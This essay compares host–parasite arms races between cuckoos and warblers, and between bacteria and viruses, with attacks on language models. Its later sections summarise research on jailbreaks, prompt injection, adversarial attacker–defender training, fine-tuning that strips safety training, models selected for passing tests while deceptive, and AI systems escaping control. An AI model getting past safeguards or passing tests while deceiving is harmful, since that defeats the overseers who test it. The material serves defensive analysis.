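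Other pairs keep coevolving. Hall, Scanlan and colleagues (2011), in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, measured resistance and infection over time in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and one of its viruses. They also tracked changes in a virus gene that helps determine which bacteria the virus can infect. The contest began with the escalation that short experiments typically find, but this slowed down. Fluctuating selection continued throughout and became increasingly important. Hall and colleagues suggest that this may be the usual outcome, because generalists in many species do less well in other ways.

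A small calculation shows how such a cost can stop an arms race. Suppose there are ten equally common types of bacteria, and each type that a virus can infect reduces its output of new viruses by 20 per cent. A virus that can infect k types then does well in proportion to

k × 0.8^k

Going from one type to two raises this by 60 per cent. Going from four to five adds nothing, and a sixth type makes the virus worse off. From then on, a virus can still gain by swapping a type that has become rare for one that has become common, which is called fluctuating selection.

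If the drawbacks of being a generalist drive the change, better conditions might delay it. Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, gave bacteria and viruses more nutrients and found less fluctuating selection. A plausible reason is that being a generalist harms well-fed organisms less.

Outside the laboratory, the evidence is mixed, even for bacteria and viruses from one kind of tree. Viruses from horse chestnut leaves were best at infecting bacteria from the recent past and worse at infecting bacteria from four months earlier in the season, which points to fluctuating selection. But *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* (Koskella and Parr, 2015) found that bacteria resisted past viruses better than current ones, however far back the viruses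 came from. Later bacteria were also more resistant than earlier ones. These results look like escalation, at least over a single season.

To study longer periods, researchers need hosts and parasites that survive storage. Water fleas (tiny crustaceans) and their parasites leave dormant stages in pond mud, with the oldest in the deepest layers. In *Host–parasite 'Red Queen' dynamics archived in pond sediment*, Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues (2007) revived both from a series of layers and tested them against each other. The parasite, a bacterium, infected water fleas from its own time better than those from other times. By adapting to its current hosts, it lost some of its ability to infect earlier ones, as fluctuating selection predicts.

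Yet the contest left the water fleas worse off. National Geographic's *Mud time capsules show evolutionary arms race between host and parasite* explains that the bacteria got no better at infecting water fleas over the years, but the infections became more severe. The bacteria produced more spores, which effectively castrated the host. A researcher who recorded only the infection rate would have wrongly concluded that neither side was gaining.

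Spottiswoode and Stevens (2012), in *Host-Parasite Arms Races and Rapid Changes in Bird Egg Appearance*, returned to the egg signatures of the tawny-flanked prinia and the cuckoo finch. They compared eggs from 2007–2009 with a collection from the same part of Zambia, most of it from the 1970s and 1980s. The old eggs were empty shells, so they also measured 34 fresh eggs before and after emptying them, and found that emptying caused no change in colour that a bird would be likely to notice.

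In that short time, the eggs of both species had spread over a range of colours nearly four times as wide, after the researchers allowed for the larger recent samples. Olive prinia eggs had become much more common, and blue had replaced red as the main colour of cuckoo finch eggs. Neither species laid eggs of the average colour in either period. Spottiswoode and Stevens speculate that a prinia egg of that colour would be vulnerable to parasites with eggs of every surrounding colour.

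Cuckoo finches from 1975 can't be tested against today's hosts, so the time-shift test used the similarity between eggs as a stand-in for the parasite's success. The old prinia eggs were closer in colour to cuckoo finch eggs of their own time than to recent ones. Recent prinia eggs were also closer to recent cuckoo finch eggs than to old ones, but this difference was small and usually disappeared when the researchers equalised the sample sizes. Contemporary eggs matched better in the old collection than they do now, which suggests that the hosts have been diversifying faster than the parasite can follow.

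The parasite's egg markings had gained on the host's in contrast and in how they were spread over the egg, but had fallen behind in size and in how much of the shell they covered. A host and a parasite can therefore be at different stages of several contests at once. The egg colours fit fluctuating selection better than simple escalation, but a long trend towards more varied eggs is hard to rule out with only two periods to compare.

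### Why the parasite may stay ahead

In 1979, the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that selection in an arms race between species should be stronger on the side that loses more when it fails. A rabbit that loses a chase dies, while the fox would only miss a meal, so selection for speed should be stronger on the rabbit. They called this the life–dinner principle. A cuckoo is in the rabbit's position because its chick dies if the host rejects the egg, whereas a host that accepts the egg loses one brood and may breed again.

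They also pointed out that selection for defenses against an enemy is weak when the enemy is rare. All of a cuckoo's ancestors fooled a host, but many of a warbler's ancestors never met a cuckoo.

At the British parasitism rate of 6 per cent, a warbler that raises four young in a normal nest and none in a parasitised one averages 3.76. A perfect defence with no drawbacks would raise this to 4, a gain of about 6 per cent. A cuckoo whose eggs improve enough to be accepted by all hosts instead of half doubles its output. By this rough estimate, selection on the cuckoo is about 16 times as strong as selection on the warbler.

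The advantage shrinks as parasitism becomes more common. If cuckoos parasitised half of all nests, the same perfect defence would double the warbler's output too. Strong selection also doesn't guarantee that a useful mutation exists. The early bacterial contests ended in the host's favour, although the viruses could reproduce only by infecting something. The African cuckoo manages about one surviving chick every four years against drongos. Dawkins and Krebs's argument explains why it shouldn't surprise us to find a parasite ahead, but it doesn't establish which side is ahead in any given case.

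### What happens to a defence when the threat fades

Cuckoos have become much rarer in England, which has given biologists a natural experiment. At Wicken Fen, reed warblers were already rejecting fewer badly matched eggs by the late 1990s, and Thorogood and Davies (2013) continued the tests until 2012. By then cuckoos parasitised only 1 per cent of nests. The warblers rejected 11 per cent of badly matched model eggs, and 38 per cent of pairs mobbed a model cuckoo, down from 90 per cent in the 1980s. Their response to other enemies at the nest had not weakened.

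Despite this decline, the warblers may still be able to defend themselves if cuckoos return, because individual birds adjust their behaviour to the local risk. The population can therefore drop a defence and take it up again without evolving.

A loss through evolution would take longer to reverse. Lahti (2005) studied village weavers introduced from Africa to Mauritius and Hispaniola, where the cuckoo that parasitises them in Africa is absent. Within a few hundred years at most, their eggs had come to vary less between females and more within each clutch. Both changes weaken the signature. A mimic that reached these islands could more easily match a random clutch, and the weavers would have to evolve the variety between females again.

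A host population that lacks a defence may have lost it or may never have had it, and the two are easy to confuse. Vinous-throated parrotbills lay blue or white eggs in Korea, where cuckoos parasitise them, but only blue eggs in Taiwan, where there are no cuckoos. *Coevolution in Action* argues that blue was probably the original colour, since related species without cuckoos also lay blue eggs. If so, the Korean birds gained a second colour that the Taiwanese birds never had.

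Many hosts keep their defences for a long time. *Egg rejection in blackbirds Turdus merula* (Ruiz-Raya, Soler and colleagues, 2016) cites a calculation that about 30 per cent of potential host species that cuckoos do not currently use still reject nearly every badly matched egg. The study itself tested blackbirds, which cuckoos now rarely parasitise, at 104 nests. The birds ejected 80 to 100 per cent of model eggs that looked like another species' eggs, and at most 13 per cent of those that looked like blackbird eggs.

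Past parasitism by cuckoos is a more likely origin of egg rejection in blackbirds than parasitism by other blackbirds, which occasionally lay in their neighbours' nests. Some biologists had proposed the latter, but the defence hardly works on a neighbour's egg. Blackbirds also attacked a model cuckoo in 46 per cent of trials and a model blackbird in 17 per cent.

Ruiz-Raya and colleagues found no sign that the blackbirds damaged or misidentified their own eggs, so keeping the defence does them little harm. The defence may also be why cuckoos leave them alone. If so, the threat would return once enough blackbirds stopped rejecting cuckoo eggs, and the low rate of parasitism is a poor guide to the defence's value.

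### Go programs and published defences

Attackers and defenders in AI research have had one of their longest contests over the board game Go. In 2022, FAR.AI's researchers published an attack that beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in more than 97 per cent of games when KataGo played at a superhuman setting. Human amateurs could beat the attacking program, but it won against KataGo by exploiting a blind spot. KataGo's developers then trained their program on positions from the attack.

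*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on positions built to resemble the attack, training repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none stopped attackers trained afterwards against the defended program. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were new versions of the original one, so the defended programs had learned to recognise examples of the weakness but still had it.

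Published defences for language models have had a similar history. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve of them with adaptive attacks. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve. The attackers succeeded by studying each defence and trying again, which the original tests had left out, rather than by waiting for better technology. An attack success rate from a fixed set of attacks corresponds to the "attackers from the past" column of a time-shift test, where a defence looks best under escalation.

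A small change in how attacks look can get more of them past a defence. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, rewrote 48 prompt injections from a standard benchmark so that each blended into a plausible series of steps and took effect later. The attackers' aims, the tools involved and the place of the injection stayed the same. The success rate rose from 6 to 21 per cent against the strongest of three defences, and from 8 to 54 per cent against another. Those defences had evidently relied on the usual injections being abrupt and out of place.

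We can also measure a defence by the effort needed to break it, since an attacker with enough time may succeed against almost anything. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The Institute's experts took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. They found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. By mid-2026, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours on Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, although the Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

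These figures come from different testers, subjects and definitions of success, so they can't be treated as a single trend. Even so, defenders seem to have gained ground recently on the most dangerous requests to the best-protected models. Seven hours of expert work is still little effort for a jailbreak that many people can reuse.

### Training against an opponent that changes

If defenders fail because they train on past attacks, they could train against an attacker that keeps learning. Yang and colleagues did this with small open models in their system, CODEL. In each round, a search program looked for injections that still worked on the current defender, prioritizing those that took effect late. The researchers then trained the defender on its failures, rewarding it for both resisting the injection and continuing the user's task. They ran ten rounds and repeated the experiment with one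 side held fixed.

| What changed during training | Attack success at the start | Attack success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 29.4% | 3.2% |
| Only the defender | 40.4% | 0% |
| Only the attacker | 27.3% | 66.2% |

The defender that faced a fixed set of attacks was the worse of the two, although it has the best final figure in the table. On the full benchmark, attacks succeeded against it 9.7 per cent of the time, compared with 4.2 per cent for the defender whose opponent kept changing. It learned most of what it would learn from the fixed attacks in the first three rounds.

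Yang and colleagues then tested the finished defender on two sets of adaptive attacks absent from its training. The attacks succeeded 8.1 and 12.4 per cent of the time, against 18.9 and 17.5 per cent for the best of the other defences they compared. The training therefore helped against new attackers, but their attacks still succeeded several times as often as those in the last round of training. Both sets used tasks from the benchmark that the defender had trained on, so attacks on unfamiliar tasks might succeed more often.

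A defender that trains only against the latest attacker may forget how to resist earlier ones, which would turn the contest into fluctuating selection. Edelman and colleagues' tiny model did something like this when it learned to resist misleading style and became vulnerable to imitation tags. To reduce this risk, *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) kept old versions of both the attacker and the defender, and each sometimes faced past versions of the other.

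Meeting past opponents helped the defender a little. In one run of each version, the defender completed 54.1 per cent of its tasks safely under attack when both sides met past opponents, and 51.7 per cent when neither did. Past opponents seem to have mattered more to the attacker, whose success rate against the original, untrained model was 65.7 per cent when both sides met them, 63.1 per cent when only the attacker did and 58.2 per cent when only the defender did.

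Training the two sides together, with past opponents included, cut the attack success rate from 41.3 to 25.8 per cent. A further stage cut it to 0.2 per cent. The researchers used the trained attackers to attack two stronger models, kept the cases in which those models finished the task safely, and trained the defender to imitate them. To find out how much the evolving attackers had contributed, they compared four versions of the defender, all trained on the same amount of data from the same stronger models.

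| Defender's starting point | Examples recorded under fixed attacks | Examples recorded under evolved attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Model trained against evolving attackers | 9.0% | 0.25% |

The figures are attack success rates, and both uses of the evolved attackers lowered them. The defender also remained about as good at ordinary tasks as before, so its wider resistance did not obviously involve a trade-off like the one a generalist virus faces.

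Zhang and colleagues then ran a test that many defences lack, in which they fixed the finished defender and let an attacker keep training against it. The attacker's highest success rate was 0.59 per cent. A low rate per attempt can still add up. When four earlier attackers had two attempts each on every task, at least one of the eight attempts succeeded in 5.0 per cent of cases.

All of these attackers had grown out of the same base model as the defender. On a separate benchmark, where GPT-5.4 wrote the adaptive attacks, 14.1 per cent succeeded against the fully trained defender, compared with 15.8 per cent against the defender without the last stage of training and 37.4 per cent against the untrained model. The last stage thus helped little against an unfamiliar attacker, although it had eliminated nearly all successful attacks by familiar ones. The tasks differed too, so the attacker's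 origin may not be the whole reason. Zhang and colleagues caution that attackers of other kinds might find weaknesses that a related one misses.

OpenAI has applied the idea on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker that the company trained against many defenders, using about as much compute as it uses for reinforcement learning on its main models. They report that this is the largest documented safety training run. In smaller controlled runs, the attacker's success fell each time the defender learned to resist an approach, and recovered when the attacker found a new one.

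The researchers also saved versions of both sides during training and played them against each other. Later attackers were better at beating nearly every version of the defender, old or new. This is the pattern of escalation, since under fluctuating selection the later attackers would have lost some of their ability against old defenders. However, an attacker that trained alone against a fixed defender became good at beating that defender but did worse against others.

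OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The model resisted 95.9 per cent of forged-reasoning attacks in one test, where GPT-5.1 had resisted 5.2 per cent. The researchers also ran GPT-Red on scenarios from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported, letting it query each model as it refined its attacks. GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new model and was below 4 per cent for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 did less well on attacks and settings withheld from training, resisting more than half of the attacks in each test and 89 per cent in the best one.

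GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. It could adapt to GPT-5.6 during the test, but GPT-5.6 was still largely facing an attacker from the past. The missing result is the success rate of a new attacker trained against GPT-5.6. OpenAI plans to keep training new attackers, which should provide that result.

Two evolving sides can also get stuck. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft trained attackers and defenders in alternation and found that the attacks became less and less varied. Two recently proposed remedies did not solve the problem. Wallace and colleagues saw the same narrowing with a single defender, but got more varied attacks by using several defenders with different strengths. A falling attack success rate in this kind of training can therefore mean either that the defender has become hard to beat or that the attacker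 has stopped producing new kinds of attack.

### Safety training that later training removes

Language models can also lose a defence after developers finish building it. Companies often fine-tune a finished model on their own data, which changes the weights that safety training adjusted. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples was enough to undo much of a model's safety training. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened it too, though less.

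Newer models have the same weakness. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which a small amount of reinforcement learning with a single harmful prompt removed the safety training from a wide range of models. That attack requires someone who wants the safeguards gone and can train the model. When harmless data weakens the safeguards, the process is more like the weavers' loss of their egg signatures, because nobody is attacking and nothing in the training rewards keeping the defence.

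The weavers took generations to change, and blackbirds have kept a defence that does them little harm. But a model can lose much of its safety training in one short fine-tuning session, even if that training didn't interfere with the new task. A company that fine-tunes a model therefore can't rely on the attack success rate the original developer published, and has to repeat the tests on its own version.

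## How far the comparison with hosts and parasites holds

Village weavers lost part of their defence on islands without cuckoos, and language models can lose part of theirs when a company fine-tunes them. These losses look alike, but we need an argument before we use one to predict the other. It might go as follows:

1. Selection on outcomes shaped both hosts and language models.
2. Hosts and models both act on cues.
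3. Both face opponents that gain by forging those cues.
4. Findings about the defences of hosts therefore carry over to models.

Even if the premises are true, a particular finding about hosts may not apply to models, because it may depend on something that hosts have and models lack. For example, the weavers' eggs changed over many generations, and a model has no generations in that sense. So we also have to ask what caused each finding and whether the same cause operates in a model.

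### Whether training resembles evolution

Natural selection and training have some mathematics in common. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, describes both with one equation:

change in θ = M × f + b + ξ

Here θ is whatever changes, such as a population's average traits or a network's weights. The force f is the slope of performance with respect to each trait or weight, and the metric M rescales the step. The bias b covers influences such as momentum, and ξ is random noise.

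In natural selection, M is the variation in the population. Suppose eggs vary in darkness with a variance of 4, and a female's relative success rises by 0.1 for each unit of darkness. If daughters lay eggs exactly as dark as their mothers laid, average darkness rises by 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 in a generation. If all the eggs are equally dark, M is zero and nothing changes, however much a darker egg would help. Simple gradient descent, the basic method for training networks, uses a fixed step size in place of M, so it changes every weight whose slope isn't zero. A host may therefore lack a defence because the right mutation never occurred, but this is a much less likely reason for a network to lack one.

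*Direct From Darwin* (2026) cites work showing that one class of evolutionary algorithms becomes equivalent to a standard form of gradient descent in the limit. But Frank stresses that the general law is an equation for dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis. It also covers Newton's method and Bayesian updating, so it is too general for us to use it to predict whether warblers and chatbots will learn the same kinds of proxy.

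Researchers can compare the two processes more directly by training language models with evolutionary methods. Evolution strategies make many randomly altered copies of a model, score them, and shift the model's weights towards those of the copies that scored well. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, report the first successful use of this method to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compared it with a common form of reinforcement learning on four tasks. The two methods reached similar accuracy but changed the weights in nearly unrelated directions, and evolution strategies changed the model's behaviour outside the task more. Learned proxies cause harm on inputs that training didn't cover, so similar training scores are weak evidence that two methods leave the same weaknesses.

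Most of the debate about evolution and training is about the larger question of whether advanced AI will have the values its makers wanted. Pessimists argue that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people use contraception, so training an AI for some goal needn't produce an AI that pursues it. *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* replies that training is more like breeding dogs, because developers choose both the environment and what to reward. It adds that gradient descent adjusts every weight on every example, while a breeder must wait for a useful mutation.

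In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the optimist argues that such dense feedback tightly limits what a network can learn. The pessimist points out that breeding goes wrong too. Selecting the chickens that lay the most eggs in a coop produces aggressive birds that make their neighbours lay less.

*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to the pessimistic book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees that feedback in training is far richer than in natural selection but argues that this is not reassuring. The instructions that natural selection produced for building humans had to fit into about 750 megabytes of DNA, which favoured simple solutions. Gradient descent calculates a correction for billions or trillions of weights on every batch of text, so a model can store a huge number of separate patterns. If that is right,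 a model may rely on many more cues than a warbler does, and removing one will leave plenty of others. For example, Wang and colleagues fixed one shortcut in role training and found another.

For learned proxies, the density of feedback probably matters less than the choice of examples. Even if training corrects every weight, it can't teach a model to tell a cue from the intended goal without examples where the two disagree, like the mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used. Developers can choose such examples, inspect the result and retrain, whereas selection could act on a warbler's ancestors only in the nests they happened to have. The premise therefore holds in a limited form, since outcomes on a restricted range of inputs shaped both systems, but developers can extend that range on purpose.

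### Cues and the opponents that forge them

Warblers and models both act on cues, but a model can also explain what prompt injection is and describe what its developers want, whereas a warbler has no concept of parentage. *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* cautions that understanding an intention doesn't guarantee acting on it. The models that represented a request as harmful and complied anyway are examples of this.

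Models also have a weakness that wild hosts lack, because developers deliberately train them to follow instructions and prompt injection exploits that trait. A wild host such as a warbler gains nothing by obeying strangers, but a model that ignored instructions would be useless. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* compares AI development to domestication, since people decide which systems to copy and can select for traits such as obedience.

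Human attackers also lack a pressure towards restraint that parasites face. *Persona Parasitology* (2026), an essay that applies the biology of parasites to chatbots, explains that a parasite that takes too much may kill its host before it can spread. Parasites that need a long relationship with one host therefore tend to be milder. A human attacker may need a model for only a few minutes, and the victim is often someone other than the model.

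### Differences that change a prediction

Individual warblers differ, so an egg that fools one may fail with the next. Copies of a model all have the same weaknesses, and there is no resistant minority that could take over. This favours attackers, but a developer can also patch every copy at once. Suppose finding an attack costs S, and the attack then earns g a day from each of n copies until a patch arrives after T days. The attacker's profit is

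n × g × T − S

With S = $10,000, n = 1,000 and g = $1, the attacker breaks even after 10 days. If the patch arrives after five days, the attacker loses $5,000, even though the attack worked on every copy. Fast detection and repair can therefore make up for a weak defence, which is impossible for a host species that needs decades to evolve egg rejection. Models with downloadable weights are an exception, because the developer can't recall old copies, so T has no limit.

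Attackers who reason can adapt faster than parasites. In the invented bacterial example, only one virus in 100 trillion had both mutations it needed to defeat two spacers, but a person who understands two safeguards can design one input against both. Attackers can also share what they find, whereas a cuckoo passes its egg pattern only to its descendants. If 100 attackers split one search equally, each contributes a hundredth of S. Boudry and Friederich point out that AI developers also borrow from one another, so a good defence can spread quickly too.

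Developers can study attacks before releasing a model, by hiring testers or training another model to attack it, and can make attacks as common in training as they like. Dawkins and Krebs's point that selection against rare enemies is weak therefore doesn't apply, at least to attacks that developers can anticipate. Attacks that nobody has imagined will still be missing from the training data.

Finally, people choose a model's intended goal, while the only standard for a host is fitness. In the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, one participant comes to think that evolution has no goal of its own, because it doesn't plan ahead. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* makes a similar point in its title. If a warbler accepts a parasite's egg that closely matches its own, because rejecting eggs would lose it more chicks on average, it is doing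 as well as selection could make it do. A developer, however, can call a harmful answer a failure even if preventing it would lose money.

Selection pushes hosts towards the level of defence that leaves them the most young, because the host itself bears the loss. Much of the harm from misuse of a model falls on people other than its developer, so the developer may spend more on safeguards than it gets back, or may spend too little. A company's keeping a safeguard for years is therefore weaker evidence that its strictness is about right than the persistence of a host's defence would be.

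### Slow selection or direct optimisation

*Persona Parasitology* is about "spiral personas", which are characters that chatbots adopt. They spread when users post text that brings out a similar character in other chatbots. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, treats the persona as the agent and the language model as the material it lives in. *Persona Parasitology* instead treats the underlying pattern of text as the parasite and the persona as a symptom. On this view, a persona could be sincerely friendly while the pattern behind it harms the user as it spreads.

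The essay predicts that variants will specialise by how they spread. A variant that depends on a long relationship with one user should become fairly mild, while one that spreads through training data can do more harm, because the user only has to upload the text. If companies suppress the personas, subtler ones should appear within months. According to the essay, personas that still looked uniform in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection.

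A commenter objected that biological parasites change almost entirely through selection because they can't do better, whereas an AI with a model of its target can improve a message directly. The reply was that much of human culture falls between these two cases. People refined ways of preparing food without knowing why they worked, and selection among these methods achieved more than any individual's reasoning. The essay's author tentatively expects the same of AI personas. Selection would have a particular advantage where defenders screen for bad intentions, because it could favour patterns whose personas have none.

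Attacks on language models show signs of both direct optimisation and copying. The adaptive attacks on twelve published defences did not need a long series of generations. But the success of one family of nearly identical attacks in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported suggests that people also copy what works. Because attackers can optimise directly, the pace of biological arms races is a poor guide to how fast attacks develop. Tracking which attacks are becoming common is still useful, since people may copy the successful ones.

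The spiral personas haven't provided a clean test. Another commenter argued that their behaviour came from how one model, GPT-4o, was trained, and that new cases largely stopped once it was withdrawn. If so, the variants probably had too few generations to specialise. The essay had listed this shortage of generations among its reservations, because the models that personas run on can be replaced within months.

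### Selecting models that only appear aligned

Evolutionary reasoning may fit better when developers test models and the best scorers influence the next generation. The tester is like the warbler, and a model that scores well without being good is like the cuckoo's egg. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated this with populations of models that each hold a set of "beliefs". Each belief has an alignment signal (its effect on test scores) and a true value (its effect on the world). A deceptive belief has a positive signal and a negative value.

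If signals and values follow bell curves centred on zero with a correlation of ρ, the share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

The deceptive share starts at 25 per cent when ρ = 0 and about 10 per cent when ρ = 0.8. Models then reproduce with a probability proportional to e^(β × test score), where β is the strength of selection. With ρ = 0, selection raised the deceptive share to 34.7 per cent on average. With ρ = 1, no deceptive models remained. Changing β mostly affected how fast the population settled, and the final deceptive share stayed between 19 and 21.4 per cent. Selecting more strongly on test scores therefore did not make up for a poor test.

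In a second version, Eicher drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive groups. The benign and deceptive groups had the same average signal, so the test couldn't separate them. When the deceptive group supplied 10 per cent of the initial beliefs, the final deceptive share was 31.8 per cent. These figures aren't quite comparable, because some beliefs from the neutral group also have a positive signal and a negative value, and so count as deceptive from the start. The result was clearer when the three groups were equally common. Average true value then ended close to zero, as we would expect if selection kept both good and deceptive beliefs.

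Eicher then tried several remedies. Tests that adapted to target common deceptive beliefs lowered average true value by 0.06 when used alone. Testers who became better at detecting true value cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Combining both remedies with mutation, which replaced some beliefs at random, cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value by 0.122 without lowering scores. Eicher didn't test the remedies in pairs, so we can't tell whether all three were needed.

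Eicher's simulation shows what would happen if models reproduced according to their test scores. It contains no real language models, its beliefs act independently, and even a very harmful belief carries no extra penalty. Boudry and Friederich doubt that deception would build up gradually over generations of AI systems, because designers would have to miss it at every stage. Eicher's result suggests that designers could miss it if good and deceptive models get the same scores on the tests they rely on. The simulation can't show whether real tests are that poor.

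### Which lessons carry over

Some lessons follow from mathematics that applies to any system judging by imperfect evidence, so they don't depend on the analogy with cuckoos. They include the trade-off between false positives and false negatives, the harm done by shared blind spots, and the way selection on a measure favours things that score well without being good. The numbers still have to come from the system in question.

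Other findings are only suggestive, because they depend on causes that may be absent in models:

- **Variety.** Mixed immunity protects bacteria, but attacks transfer between language models too easily for a mix of models to help as much.
- **Adjusting to risk.** Warblers reject more eggs after seeing a cuckoo. A developer could tighten its safeguards when it detects a wave of attacks, but attackers might learn to set off false alarms.
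- **One defence blocking another.** Egg rejection can leave too few cuckoo chicks for chick rejection to evolve. A company with a good first classifier might likewise see little reason to pay for a second, but it can plan for the day the first one fails.
- **Fluctuating selection.** The drawbacks of being a generalist can end an arms race between viruses and bacteria, but wider resistance may not have similar drawbacks for a model.

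The comparison doesn't predict the pace of the arms race, because attackers can design and share their methods and developers can patch every copy. Biology also doesn't support a general rule that attackers win. Some hosts came out ahead, including fork-tailed drongos and the bacteria in many early laboratory contests. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* lists attackers' usual success against machine-learning systems as a parallel with evolution, where arms races are very common, but arms races can be common without parasites usually winning them.

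We also can't infer from hosts tolerating some parasites that developers must tolerate some attacks. A warbler that accepts a cuckoo's egg can't change its eyesight or beak, but a developer can redesign the system so that a mistaken rejection does less harm.

Some of these differences would disappear if AI systems escaped human control. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestic animals going feral. Systems that copied themselves without supervision, with variation between copies, could evolve by natural selection, and nobody could patch them all at once.
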